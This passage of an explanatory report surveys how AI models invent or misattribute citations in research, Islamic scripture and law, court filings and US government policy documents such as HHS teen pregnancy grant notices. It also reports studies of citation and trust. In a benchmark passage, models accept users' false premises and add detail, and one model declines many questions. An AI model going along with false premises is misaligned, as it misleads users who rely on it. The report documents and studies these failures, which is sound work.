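| Naser: ten models without search | Match with a real work scores below 80 out of 100 | 11.4–56.8% | Match scores below 65 | 9.3–23.8% |
| Rao and colleagues: ten systems on finance, science and technology | Page does not load | 5.4–18.5% | Page does not load and has no archived copy | 3.0–13.3% |
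| Fan and colleagues: two models with search, research questions | Source does not support the claim | 29.5–51.6% | Source does not exist or has wrong details | 6.4–7.0% |

In Naser's scoring, the title is worth 60 points, and the authors and the year are worth 20 each. A reference that gives a real paper's exact title but entirely wrong authors and the wrong year scores 60 and counts as an invention, even under the looser rule. Only 6% of the failures, or about 2.5% of all references in the audit, scored below 30, meaning they resembled no real work. The true share of inventions is probably higher, because an invented title such as *The Duty to Hear* would share several words with real titles and so could score above 30.

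### From one citation to a whole answer

A low rate per citation can still affect many answers. Suppose that 5% of citations are inventions, close to the 4.8% that Rao and colleagues found for systems that search and answer directly. If errors are independent, the chance that all eight citations in an answer are real is 0.95 multiplied by itself eight times, or about 66%. The other 34% of answers contain at least one invention. In general, with an error rate of *p* and *n* citations, the share of answers with at least one invention is

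1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

For a reply that cites only one source, the share is 5%. It is much higher for long reports. OpenAI's deep research agent gave about 41 addresses per report and invented 3.5% of them, so by this formula about 77% of its reports would contain at least one invented address.

Real errors are unlikely to be independent, because some topics are harder than others and a model may repeat its own mistakes. Fan and colleagues found that between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in a model's first reply reappeared later in the conversation. When errors cluster, fewer answers contain any, but the affected answers contain more. If errors were clustered as much as possible, 5% of answers would have eight false citations each and the rest would have none. If they were spread as widely as possible, 40% of answers would have one each. The estimate of 34% is therefore near the top of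 the possible range of 5% to 40%.

Counts based on whole answers can be much lower. In *AI misuse of retracted literature*, a study of chatbot answers about stem cell research, ChatGPT-4o invented 5 articles across 93 questions and Grok 3 invented 15, so at most about 5% of ChatGPT's answers and 16% of Grok's contained an invented article.

### Invented references in published research

People who copy references from a chatbot can catch the false ones before they publish, but many don't. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. The papers came from PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical journal articles, and from arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN, where researchers post papers before peer review.

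Some real references fail to match a database because they contain typing errors or the database is incomplete. Zhao and colleagues therefore measured what share of references failed to match before chatbots became common and attributed any later increase to language models, rather than labelling individual references as invented. For example, if 1% had failed before and 1.4% failed afterwards, they would attribute the extra 0.4 percentage points to the models.

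The failure rate was fairly stable until late 2022 and then rose, most steeply from mid-2024. By August 2025 the excess was 0.21% of references on bioRxiv, 0.27% in PubMed Central, 0.39% on arXiv and 1.91% on SSRN, which hosts papers in social science, law and the humanities. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 146,932 invented references were added to the four collections in 2025, assuming the trend up to August continued to the end of the year.

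Papers whose wording showed more signs of AI use also had more references to nonexistent titles, which supports AI use as an explanation for the increase after 2022. The increase could still have other causes, such as a change in the kinds of sources that authors cite. The estimate may be too low, because the method counts only nonexistent titles and misses real papers cited for claims that those papers don't support.

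The false references also tended to name prominent researchers. On arXiv, the real researchers named in invented references had on average 68.8% more publications than those named in comparable real references. If models do the same in moral advice, they would attribute invented books to famous philosophers more often than to obscure ones, which would make the appeal to authority look stronger.

Checks before publication stop only a minority of nonexistent references. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of those submitted to arXiv pass its moderators, who do not systematically check reference lists. When they traced bioRxiv papers to the journals that later published them, 85.3% of the nonexistent references were still there. One reason may be that many peer reviewers don't check references thoroughly. In a survey by Xu and colleagues, 23 of the 30 reviewers who answered said they don't.

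Ethics journals have had the same problem. Retraction Watch, a news site that covers errors and misconduct in research, reported on a paper in the *Journal of Academic Ethics* about whistleblowing by people with disabilities in Ethiopian public education. Erja Moore, an independent researcher in Finland, could not find some of the works it cited. She then checked all 29 references and concluded that at least 19 appeared to be invented. Many credited a nonexistent article to researchers who had written other work on the topic. Eleven cited the *Journal of Business Ethics*, which Springer Nature also publishes. The corresponding author told Retraction Watch that he and his co-authors had used ChatGPT to generate the references, but that the research and data were real.

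The second case involved a moral argument. In August 2025 the *Journal of Medical Ethics* published an article by Alexis Demas against the Enhanced Games, a sporting competition that allows performance-enhancing drugs. In *Trust, Trouble, and Generative Slip-Ups in Academic Philosophy*, Gibson (2026) recounts that Ognjen Arandjelović criticized the article the following March in a rival journal, *Bioethics*, saying that some citations were fabricated and that other sources did not support the claims. Arandjelović took this as a sign of AI involvement and warned that "ethics language can launder factual unreliability". Gibson gives no count of the false references and reports no admission that Demas used AI, so the case is weaker evidence about AI than the first.

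### How people compare

People made untraceable references long before chatbots. Xu and colleagues also checked 2.2 million references in 56,381 papers from eight conferences on AI and computer security between 2020 and 2025. A program flagged suspicious references, and 16 research assistants reviewed them by hand and confirmed that 739 were invalid, or about one in 3,000 of all those checked. The share of papers with at least one invalid reference was between 0.76% and 0.98% each year from 2020 to 2024, and rose to 1.61% in 2025.

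Some of these errors had nothing to do with AI. A security paper from 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, cites a paper that does not appear in the 2021 conference proceedings it names. Another 16 papers give the same wrong title for a real article, probably because a website's "cite" button supplied it.

The best model in the test by Xu and colleagues failed about 400 times as often as human authors did in these papers. The comparison favors people, though, because authors can look up their references and have months to correct them, while the models had to supply a set number of references, mostly from memory. A fairer test would ask researchers to list 30 papers without looking anything up.

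Counts of untraceable titles also leave out human authors who cite a real work for something it doesn't say. CiteME, a 2024 benchmark described by Rao and colleagues, comes closer to testing whether people and models know which source goes with which claim. It gives them an excerpt from a text and has them identify the paper the excerpt cites. Leading models at the time were right in 4% to 18% of cases, or up to 35% with search and other tools, while human experts were right in 70%.

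## Invented scripture and misattributed religious rulings

Researchers have measured false authority more directly in religious guidance than in other kinds of moral advice. Almost all of this work concerns Islam, where people who ask whether something is permitted often expect an answer backed by a text. In several studies, experts in Islam checked what AI models quoted or claimed. But many of the questions were about doctrine, history or ritual, so the results only partly cover advice on how to treat other people.

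### Verses, hadith and rulings

Muslims regard the Qur'an as the word of God, so a genuine verse has the highest authority. People can still disagree about what it means and whether it applies to a particular case.

A hadith is a report of something the Prophet Muhammad said, did or tacitly approved. It has a text and a chain of narrators, the people who passed the report on. Scholars grade hadith partly by how reliable the chain is, and a weak hadith has much less authority than a sound one. Sunni Muslims, the largest branch of Islam, give special standing to six collections, of which *Sahih al-Bukhari* and *Sahih Muslim* are the best known.

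A juristic ruling is a legal scholar's conclusion about what Islamic law requires, and a fatwa is a ruling given in answer to a question. Jurists work from the Qur'an, hadith, scholarly consensus and analogy. Jurists from different schools can reach different but equally legitimate answers to the same question.

Verses and sound hadith have deontic authority for believers, meaning a right to direct them, while a jurist's authority rests largely on knowledge. Inventing a ruling therefore misreports an expert, while inventing a verse gives believers a command that their religion does not contain. *Ansari* (2026), which describes an AI assistant for Muslims, says a model that invents a hadith "manufactures religious authority".

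### How often models misquote scripture

In *IslamicEval 2025*, Mubarak, Malhas and colleagues (2025) asked six models 251 questions in Arabic and told them to cite evidence from the Qur'an and hadith. Experts in Islamic studies then marked every quotation as correct or incorrect, checking the hadith against the six collections.

| Model | Verses quoted | Correct | Hadith quoted | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
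| ALLaM-7B | 1,104 | 84.1% | 654 | 59.3% |
| Gemma-2-9B, further trained, with retrieval | 1,634 | 82.0% | 467 | 63.2% |
| Gemma-2-9B, further trained | 548 | 65.3% | 372 | 38.2% |
| Jais-13B | 151 | 41.7% | 83 | 26.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 379 | 6.9% | 55 | 1.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 797 | 4.8% | 564 | 0.5% |

Every model did worse on hadith than on Qur'anic verses. Mubarak and colleagues attribute this to the hadith collections being far larger and more varied than the Qur'an, which is fairly short and standardised.

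Some of the wrong quotations were distorted versions of real texts, and others had no genuine original. About two thirds of the errors that the researchers used to test correction software had no valid correction. A few of these may be real hadith from outside the six collections, but many must be inventions.

*Ansari* argues that retrieval solves this problem because a model can then cite only what it has retrieved. The two Gemma rows show that retrieval helps a great deal, but 18% of the verses and 37% of the hadith were still wrong with it.

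All six models were small, and leading models probably do much better. *IslamicMMLU* (2026) reports that Google's Gemini 3 Flash correctly answered 99% of its multiple-choice questions on identifying verses. But choosing from four options is easier than reproducing a verse from memory.

### How often models get Islamic law wrong

In *IslamicLegalBench*, Elmahjub, Qadir and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on 718 questions about Islamic law. The questions were divided into 13 tasks and came from 38 books spanning seven schools and some 1,200 years. Some tasks only required the models to name a book's author, school or century, while others required them to give the conditions of a valid contract or the reason behind a rule. The models answered without looking anything up, and OpenAI's o3 model compared their answers with an expert's.

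When the models were given worked examples first, their overall hallucination rates ranged from 19.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 59.2% for OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B. GPT-5's rate was 21.3%.

The scoring rules behind these figures treated every incorrect answer as a hallucination, along with partly correct answers that contained an invented or misattributed detail. Placing a real book in the wrong century therefore counted as a hallucination, so the figures do not show how often the models invented a source.

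The overall rates are also averages of the 13 task rates, so a task with five questions counts as much as one with 267. If every question counts equally, the range is lower, from about 15% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 47% for GPT-OSS-120B.

One task comes closer to measuring false authority. Its 83 questions cover whether a law book's author mentions another jurist's opinion and, if so, whose. Hallucination rates ranged from 24% to 64%, and no model answered more than 47% correctly. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest rate partly because it declined to answer 27% of the questions, while most of the other models almost never declined. However, some errors may come from models wrongly answering that no other jurist's opinion is mentioned, rather than naming the wrong jurist.

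The models hallucinated less when they could reason from general principles. Their hallucination rates were 0% to 35% on questions about the legal maxim behind a rule, compared with 35% to 76% on questions requiring an exact list of conditions. An answer can therefore explain the purpose of a rule well and still credit a jurist with conditions the jurist never set.

Users can also introduce the error. Elmahjub and colleagues included 51 questions with a false assumption in their test of AI models. One was how the jurist al-Hilli had organised the hadith in *Al-Kafi*, a collection that al-Kulayni actually compiled. GPT-OSS-120B accepted 86% of the false assumptions, GPT-5 accepted 18%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each accepted 8%. A user who misremembers who said something may therefore get an answer that repeats the mistake and adds detail to it.

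### Why everyday answers seem to contain fewer inventions

In *AI and Authenticity in Islamic Research*, Akbar, Hussain and colleagues (2026) used a method closer to how people ordinarily ask for advice. Volunteers in Australia and the United Kingdom put questions to any chatbot they liked. Some questions were factual, and others were personal, such as "I feel guilty for past sins, what does Islam say?" The researchers wrote 50 questions but based their conclusions on the 25 with the fullest responses.

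Akbar and colleagues found that vague references were much more common than invented ones. Chatbots often cited hadith without a number, or wrote "scholars have said" without naming anyone. On disputed questions, such as whether Islam allows music, the chatbots merged different scholars' opinions. The researchers call these faults "common" and possible invented citations "rare", but they give no counts.

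The "rare" category covers references that looked authentic but gave too little information to trace, so it doesn't establish that any reference was invented. Inventions could also go unnoticed among the vague references, because a reader who sees only "the Prophet said" has to search for the hadith to find out whether it exists.

These results are compatible with the high rates in IslamicLegalBench, which counts errors of every kind, including many unrelated to citations. The questions also differed. Elmahjub and colleagues favoured books that people seldom discuss online, so that models could not simply repeat memorised text. The volunteers asked about honesty, patience and prayer, and the chatbots kept returning to a few famous texts that models probably recall well, such as the hadith "Actions are judged by intentions".

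The form of the question also affects how specific an attribution has to be. A model asked which jurist held an opinion has to name one or state that it can't, whereas a chatbot answering an open question about music can cite "some scholars".

A third study suggests that models more often misuse real sources than invent them. *HalluTruthQA-4K* (Bekhouche, Bouchekif and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,000 answers that Fanar, a small Arabic model, gave to questions about Islam, and had an expert mark each error. About half of the answers (49.7%) contained at least one error, and 61% of the errors involved faulty evidence, such as a citation that did not fit the claim. In one answer, Fanar cited verses to support the claim that the Qur'an describes Moses as a shipbuilder, but the prophet who builds a ship is Noah.

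Invented people, sources, events and explanations accounted for only 11% of the errors across the study's four subjects (Islam, history, science and geography). Geography had the highest share, at 29%, so the share for Islam was probably below 11%.

Models invented quotations much more often in the IslamicEval answers, where the prompt required them to quote. Small models often made up a text when they could not reproduce a suitable real one. The same may happen in moral advice when a user insists on a quotation from scripture or a philosopher, though neither study directly compared prompts that require quotations with prompts that don't.

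### Checking quotations against a fixed text

A program can test a quotation from the Qur'an by searching the standard Arabic text for the quoted words, but no such test exists for most moral claims. If the words are missing from the text, the quotation is false or at least inexact.

Mubarak and colleagues turned this idea into a competition with three stages: finding the quotations in a model's answer, judging whether each is accurate, and supplying the correct text. The best system for the second stage looked up similar passages and had a language model compare the wording, strictly for verses and more leniently for hadith. It judged 89.8% of quotations correctly, while a program that approved everything would have scored 70%.

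Correction was far harder. The best team scored 68.2%, but declaring every error impossible to correct would have scored 67.5%. Mubarak and colleagues conclude that developers should prevent false quotations during writing instead of correcting them afterwards.

A checker can be more accurate if it is allowed to withhold an answer. In *When the Model Shouldn't Cite*, Rushdi, Khan and Akengin compared seven model outputs for each wrong quotation and gave no correction when the outputs disagreed too much. On the competition's practice data, this method withheld an answer in 44% of cases and was 94% accurate on the rest.

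Checking a whole answer takes more than matching words. In *Detecting Hallucinations and Recovering Verified Answers in Arabic Islamic Question Answering*, Ziani (2026) trained a model to judge whether an answer from Fanar contains an error. It judged 93.5% of 600 answers correctly. Its true accuracy may be lower, because Ziani trained it on 600 examples from the same dataset that appear to be the same answers it was tested on.

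The detector matches words, so it can miss errors about who said them. In one case, it accepted an answer in which Fanar attributed a prayer to the prophet Hud. The words are in the Qur'an (7:89), but the prophet Shu'ayb speaks them. In another case, Fanar was asked which verse makes fasting obligatory and answered 2:185. The detector accepted this, which counted as an error because the answer key lists 2:183. But 2:185 also commands fasting, so accepting the answer was reasonable.

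Hadith also raise the problem of authenticity, because a quotation can match a collection exactly and still come from a report that scholars consider weak or whose grade they dispute. In the *IslamicMMLU* test, Gemini 3 Flash was almost perfect at identifying verses but was right about the authenticity of hadith only 83% of the time. IslamicEval's *When a model quotes scripture, is it telling the truth?* announces the 2026 edition of the competition, which has separate labels for a hadith's text, chain of narrators and claimed collection. This should help to catch real sayings given a false chain or the wrong collection.

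Exact matching doesn't work for paraphrases and translations, because a faithful one may share no wording with the original. The checker must judge the meaning instead, and small changes can matter. *Ansari* counts a paraphrase as a serious error if it drops the chain of narrators or presents a minority opinion as the mainstream one.

Islamic legal rulings are harder to verify than scripture because they have no fixed canon. Jurists' opinions are scattered across centuries of manuals, commentaries and fatwa collections, many of which are not searchable. To check whether a school forbids a certain contract, someone has to find the right book, understand its terms and know whether later jurists of that school still accept the ruling. An answer can also mislead by reporting one school's view accurately but presenting it as the view of all Muslims.

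One way to avoid the problem is to limit what a system may say. According to Elmahjub and colleagues, Saudi Arabia's Fatwa Robot draws only on previously verified fatwas and connects users to a live scholar when a question goes beyond them.

### The Bible, the Talmud and other scriptures

Evidence on other religions is much thinner. Chao (2026), in *When AI Is Your Pastor*, tested 14 models on 120 situations in which someone might seek Christian guidance. In one, a person feels unsafe at home, but their spouse says the church's teaching on submission means they should stay. Chao lists invented Bible references and made-up sayings of theologians among the errors models can make. But the test measures whether the guidance is appropriate, not whether models know what the Bible says.

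*Can LLMs Write Faithfully?* (Mushtaq, Naeem and colleagues, 2025) mentions a 2024 study that documented fabricated biblical citations in theological education, but gives no rate. Experts do not appear to have counted false quotations from the Bible or the Talmud, the central text of Jewish law, as they have for the Qur'an and hadith. None of the studies described here covers Hindu, Buddhist or Sikh scripture.

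The Islamic results may apply only partly to Christian and Jewish texts. Famous Bible verses appear all over the internet, so models probably quote them well, and chapter and verse numbers make them easy to look up. But the Bible exists in many translations, so a checker would need to know which one a model was quoting. The Talmud records arguments between named rabbis, so a model could quote it accurately and still credit the words to the wrong rabbi, or present as law an opinion that later authorities rejected.

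## Invented cases and studies in law and government policy

Courts, like religious communities, treat some texts as binding. In common-law countries such as England and the United States, judges must follow a higher court's ruling on the same legal question, even when they think it is wrong. A binding precedent, like a statute, can settle a question, while a study can only support one side. Judges may consider rulings from lower courts or other countries but do not have to follow them.

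Suppose the private university asks a chatbot whether it may cancel the talk, and the chatbot replies that an appeal court has barred private universities from withdrawing invitations to speakers. If that ruling is real and binding, the university must let the talk go ahead, however much its students' distress matters to it. If the chatbot invented the ruling, the university may give up a choice the law leaves open. An invented study would also mislead the university, but its leaders would still know they had a decision to make.

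### How often AI tools get the law wrong

The best-known early test of general-purpose models is *Large Legal Fictions* (2024), by Matthew Dahl and colleagues. They asked the models factual questions about randomly chosen US federal court cases, such as which judge wrote an opinion. The rate of false answers ranged from 58% for GPT-4 to 88% for Meta's Llama 2.

Specialist legal AI tools search a library of real cases before they answer. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) puts their hallucination rate at 17% to 33%, citing a 2025 article by Varun Magesh and colleagues. That article counted an answer as a hallucination if it misstated the law or cited a real source that didn't support its claim, so the figures don't show how often the tools invented a case.

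Both teams tested systems that are now at least two years old, but court records show that tools sold to lawyers were still making mistakes in 2026. Vaquill, a legal data company, describes an April 2026 case, *United States v. Farris*, in which a lawyer admitted using Westlaw's research assistant, CoCounsel. The appeals court warned that even products from trusted legal publishers still carry a risk of errors.

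### Invented precedents in court

The most famous case, *Mata v. Avianca*, began as a personal injury claim against an airline. Charlotin recounts in *AI Hallucination Cases* that the claimant's lawyers turned to ChatGPT because their research subscription gave them little access to federal precedent. They cited at least six decisions that did not exist. When the airline's lawyers and the court questioned the citations, the claimant's lawyers submitted supposed copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also written.

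In June 2023 Judge P. Kevin Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 and ordered them to write to their client and to every judge whose name appeared on a fake opinion. He punished them partly for defending the fake opinions instead of correcting the record. US federal rules require a legal argument to rest on existing law or on a reasonable case for changing it. Castel wrote that "a fake opinion is not 'existing law,'" as quoted by Hicks (2026) in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*.

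Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, keeps a public database of such decisions. It covers cases worldwide in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on AI-generated falsehoods, plus a few in which AI use was only alleged. It has grown quickly:

| Date | Decisions in the database | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Late December 2025 | about 712 | Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) |
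| 17 May 2026 | 1,455 | Charlotin |
| 10 October 2026 | 2,184 | Vaquill |

Between May and October, Charlotin added about five decisions a day, though some may have been older rulings that he had only just found.

Of the 2,184 decisions, 1,492 came from the United States. Vaquill downloaded the data and counted 885 US entries that involved people representing themselves and 587 that involved a lawyer. The number involving lawyers rose from 4 for 2023 to 14 for 2024, 207 for 2025 and 361 for 2026 up to mid-October.

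These numbers do not give an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings contained AI research that no one challenged. They also show little about which tools produced the errors, since 466 of the 587 entries involving US lawyers list the tool as "Implied" or "Unidentified".

Counts for the United Kingdom are smaller and depend on what counts as a case. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026), a list kept by a barrister, reached 100 suspected and confirmed cases in October. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism searched published judgments and found at least 25 affected cases in England and Wales in 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *Bureau Trawl Shared With Guardian Finds at Least 25 England and Wales* (2026). Some of those cases involved AI-written witness statements rather than invented law.

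*AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (2026) reproduces part of a Guardian report that a senior crown prosecutor had cited an imaginary precedent to the High Court. The newspaper understood that the precedent came from an AI response to an internet search. Two judges called the prosecutor's explanation "unsatisfactory".

A false precedent does more damage when more of the argument depends on it. Bot Mutiny describes a $21 million dispute between two Nigerian oil companies in which a barrister based an argument on a ruling that AI had invented and attributed to a senior judge. The argument had no other legal basis.

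False quotations had less effect on the outcome of an American case from May 2026. The news agency AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) describes how a clerk caught fabricated quotations in the first draft of a lawyer's filing. The lawyer asked the AI model Claude to fix them, then filed the result without reading it. The judge found seven others that misrepresented earlier rulings or did not appear in them, and fined the lawyer $1,000 but still granted part of the motion.

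A lawyer also can't repair a false citation just by deleting it. In *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, an Oregon case that Vaquill summarises, lawyers removed the fake cases from a filing but left in the statements of law that the cases had been cited for, which then had nothing to support them. The court refused to accept this as a correction and called it a cover-up.

### The US teen pregnancy grants

In court, the other side has a reason to look up every citation, but readers of a government policy document seldom have one. In a dispute over grants to prevent teenage pregnancy, however, groups that had lost their funding went to court and looked for the studies cited in a policy document's footnotes.

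Congress has paid for the Teen Pregnancy Prevention Program since 2010. By law, about three quarters of the grant money goes to copying programs that rigorous evaluation has proved effective, and the rest goes to developing and testing new ones. On 23 June 2026 the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) invited applications for both kinds of grant in two notices. Under new conditions, funded programs had to teach "body literacy", which HHS defined as understanding how the body functions in a state of health, and "sexual risk avoidance", or abstinence. Three days later HHS cancelled nearly all the existing grants.

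Two counties, a Planned Parenthood branch and the sex education organization SIECUS sued. On 4 July a legal assistant working for them tried to find the seven articles HHS had cited in the two notices. She searched the web, the journals' contents pages, the authors' publication lists and two research databases. *Plaintiffs’ Motion for 5 U.S.C. § 705 Stay and Preliminary Injunction* (Torcello, Talmor and colleagues, 2026) describes what she found.

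The table covers the six articles cited in *Replicating Effective Teen Pregnancy Prevention (TPP) Programs* (2026), the HHS Office of Population Affairs' notice for proven programs.

| Work, as HHS cited it | HHS's claim | Result of the search |
|---|---|---|
| Hall and colleagues, "Understanding Factors Contributing to Unintended Pregnancy" (2012) | Many young women know too little about their bodies to make informed decisions about sex | No such article found |
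| Polis and Zabin, "Missed Conception" (2012) | The same claim | A similar title by the same authors, in another journal |
| Manhart and colleagues, "Sex Partner Concurrency", on adolescents (2011) | Adolescents who learn body literacy make healthier decisions | A similar title by Manhart, in another journal, about adults aged 18 to 39 |
| Klaus, *Abstinence and Teen Fertility Awareness* (2004) | Girls who learn body literacy are much more likely to remain abstinent | No such work found |
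| Sinai and colleagues, on fertility awareness and family planning (2012) | The same claim | A similar title in another journal, about how well these methods prevent pregnancy |
| O'Donnell, "Definition of Health Promotion 2.0" (2009) | People change their habits more easily with a mix of knowledge, motivation, skills and opportunity | Found as cited |

The seventh article, about teaching pelvic health in schools, was also real, but HHS cited it only in the notice for new programs. Two of the seven sources appear to be invented, and three are garbled. At least two of the garbled ones resemble real articles that do not support HHS's claims.

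The one sound reference in the table supports only a general remark about changing habits. All five sources for the claims about body literacy failed the existence check. In a footnote, HHS even summarised the Klaus study as finding that girls who received this education started having sex later than their peers.

In the notice, HHS also appeals to an unnamed authority. It told programs to present finishing education, working and marrying before having children as a path to stability. It wrote that "research indicates" a much lower risk of poverty for people who follow this sequence, but it named no study.

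HHS also required programs to let parents withdraw their children from content that conflicts with their religion, citing the Supreme Court's decision in *Mahmoud v. Taylor*. HHS acknowledged that the case concerns school programs during school hours, but it also applied the requirement to programs outside schools. The plaintiffs argued that HHS had not explained why the decision was relevant to those programs. If they are right, HHS cited a real case that does not support applying the requirement outside schools.

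### What the court decided

In a *Memorandum Opinion* dated 19 August 2026, Judge Christopher Cooper of the US District Court for the District of Columbia found that the new policy was probably "arbitrary and capricious", a ground on which courts can strike down a decision that a government agency has not reasonably explained. He noted that some of the studies the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) cited appeared not to exist or not to support its claims, and called this "a hallmark of AI-generated citations".

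HealthDay (2026) credited Cooper with the count of invented and untraceable articles, but he was quoting the plaintiffs' declaration. HHS had the chance to respond to the count, and Cooper describes the evidence against the policy as uncontroverted.

The false citations take up only a few lines of a 61-page opinion. Cooper gave several other reasons for his decision:

- HHS told programs not to "normalize" sexual activity among minors but never defined the word, so they could not tell what was allowed.
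- The evidence before the court indicated that abstinence-only teaching generally fails to delay sex or reduce pregnancies.
- HHS conceded that standards for teaching body literacy barely exist, and the plaintiffs knew of no established program built around it. Nobody can copy a proven program that has never been run.
- HHS dropped several earlier practices, such as five-year grants, without acknowledging or explaining the change.

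Cooper also agreed that HHS had not explained its use of *Mahmoud*. Another judge had already struck down earlier versions of several of the conditions in October 2025 because they were vague and HHS had not justified them. Cooper would probably have reached the same result even if every footnote had been accurate.

Cooper (2026), in *Order on Plaintiffs’ Motion for Preliminary Injunction*, barred HHS from carrying out the policy until the case is decided. He did not restore the cancelled grants, because it was unclear whether his court or the Court of Federal Claims had the power to do so. Cooper warned that his conclusions could change once he had the full record.

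### Whether AI produced the false footnotes

Cooper observed that the errors looked like AI errors, but he did not find that HHS had used AI. Torcello and colleagues argued that AI use was a reasonable inference. According to HealthDay, HHS did not reply to The Washington Post's request for comment.

The inference is strong. Three of the citations combine real researchers and a nearly correct title with the wrong journal, much like the blended references Niimi found in GPT-4.1's answers. The Manhart citation is the most revealing, because a typing error is unlikely to turn a study of adults aged 18 to 39 into a study of adolescents, but a language model writing about adolescents could easily complete the title that way. Five of the seven references were wrong, which also looks unusual for human work. Xu and colleagues confirmed only about one invalid reference in 3,000 in computing conference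 papers.

An official could instead have written the references carelessly from memory, or copied them from an advocacy group's document without opening the articles. An official who wanted evidence about teenagers could also have altered the title on purpose. Drafts or chatbot logs could show what happened, but the case against the policy doesn't depend on the answer, because a study that doesn't exist provides no evidence for a requirement.

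### False sources in other government documents

The same department had a similar problem a year earlier. In May 2025 the White House published the *MAHA Report* (for "Make America Healthy Again"), an assessment of children's health led by the HHS secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr. The news site NOTUS found that some of the studies it cited did not exist, including one on adolescent anxiety and others on drug advertising. HealthDay reports that The Washington Post then reviewed all 522 footnotes in the first version and found at least 21 dead links and several nonexistent studies.

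The Post also found markers from OpenAI's software in some of the web addresses. These are better evidence of AI use than the pattern of errors, which was all the court had in the grants case. The administration blamed formatting problems, corrected the references and said the substance of the report had not changed.

The consulting firm Deloitte gave two governments reports that cited false sources. In Australia, the employment department had paid it about A$440,000 to review the computer system that penalises welfare recipients for missing obligations such as appointments. Christopher Rudge, a law researcher at the University of Sydney, noticed that the report cited academic works that did not exist and that its discussion of the law included an invented quotation from a real court judgment. In October 2025 the department published a corrected version that disclosed the use of an OpenAI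 model. Deloitte repaid part of its fee, and the department said the recommendations had not changed.

In Canada, the province of Newfoundland and Labrador paid Deloitte nearly C$1.6 million for a plan to staff its health service. The Independent, a local news site, reported in November 2025 that at least four citations in the plan were false. Some supported claims about whether measures such as recruitment bonuses were worth their cost. Deloitte said it had used AI for a small number of citations but not to write the plan. It promised corrections and stood by its recommendations.

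In April 2026, South Africa's government published a draft national policy on AI for public comment. It withdrew the whole draft the same month, after the news site News24 reported that the reference list contained works that did not exist. The communications minister, Solly Malatsi, said the most plausible explanation was that someone had included AI-generated citations without checking them. The policy had not yet taken effect.

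### Whether the false sources shaped the decisions

A false source can influence a decision, or officials can add one afterwards to make the decision look well supported. The documents in these cases rarely show which happened, because they record the final text and not how it was drafted.

The grants case has the fullest record, and it mostly suggests that the false footnotes were added to a policy HHS had already chosen. In July 2025, almost a year before the footnotes appeared, HHS told grant recipients to let parents opt out, to teach the health risks of contraception and to avoid "normalizing" sex among minors. At the 2026 hearing, the government's lawyer said that the agency had changed course because of the incoming administration, and that the notices reflected its priorities.

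The record is less clear about body literacy. HHS mentioned it only in passing in 2025 and made it compulsory in 2026, so a chatbot's account of studies showing that it works could have persuaded an official. But Torcello and colleagues point out that HHS was also promoting body literacy in a program to train clinics in treating infertility. That suggests a wider commitment to the idea, but doesn't show where the commitment came from.

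Even if the sources played no part in the decision, they still mattered to its justification. Congress reserved most of the money for programs with proof that they work, and HHS promised "gold standard science" in the same notice. HHS therefore needed evidence, but without the five false citations, the notice contains no study linking body literacy to sexual behavior. HHS could not easily dismiss the citations as decoration, because US courts judge an agency's decision by the reasons it gave at the time.

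The same problem arises when a government or consultant corrects the references but keeps the conclusions. This can be legitimate if other evidence supports the conclusions, and a staffing plan of several hundred pages may well be sound without four of its citations. But the government or consultant then needs to show which evidence supports each affected claim, not just give a general assurance that the findings still stand. The Oregon court rejected a similar correction when the lawyers deleted their fake cases and left the legal claims in place.

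People wrote or commissioned these documents, and none of them is moral advice from a chatbot. Where AI was involved, it seems mainly to have supplied evidence for positions that people then adopted as their own. Most of the false studies were about facts rather than values. Even if the Klaus study had been real and sound, officials would still have had to decide whether public money should promote abstinence and marriage.

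## Whether citations make people trust an answer

The false footnotes in the grants notices were discovered because a legal assistant looked for the articles they cited. Most people who ask a chatbot for advice have no one to check its citations, so the effect of a false citation depends largely on how they react to it without that check.

Trust is how reliable a reader believes an answer is. Reliance is whether the reader acts on it, for example by giving the same answer in a test. Persuasion is how much the reader's opinion changes. Researchers need to measure these separately. A student who already wants the university's talk to go ahead may trust a reply that cites Mill without changing their mind, while an opponent may distrust the chatbot but still find its argument convincing.

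People can also trust a model less without relying on it less. *PaperTrail* (2026) describes a tool that shows the evidence behind each claim in an AI model's answers about research papers. The 26 participants trusted the model less with the tool than with a plainer interface (a drop of 0.44 standard deviations), but their reliance on the model did not fall measurably. With so few participants, the experiment could have missed a small change in reliance.

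Relying on an AI system's answer is not always a mistake, so studies should also report results for right and wrong answers separately. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) cites earlier research in which explanations made people agree with an AI system more often whether or not it was correct. An average over all answers would not show whether agreement rose for both right and wrong answers or only for right ones.

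### Trust in answers with relevant and random links

Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, invited 303 people to ask a chatbot ten questions each, on any subject. GPT-4 wrote the answers, and the researchers cut them to three sentences. Participants saw no citations, one, or five. Each citation was a number in brackets that showed its web address only when the participant moved the mouse over it. Some people got relevant links, which a program found by searching Google for the text of the answer. Others got random links taken from earlier participants' questions.

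On a scale from 1 to 10, average trust was 7.73 with no citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The gains over no citations were small (about 0.16 and 0.19 standard deviations), and the difference between one citation and five was not statistically significant.

Ding and colleagues conclude that even random citations raised trust, but their evidence for this is weaker than it sounds. In their statistical model, having citations added 0.394 points and making them random subtracted 0.268, which puts answers with random citations only about 0.13 points above answers with none. They did not test this gap directly, and it could easily be due to chance. They also treated each person's ten ratings as independent, although one person's ratings tend to be alike, so all of their results look more certain than they are.

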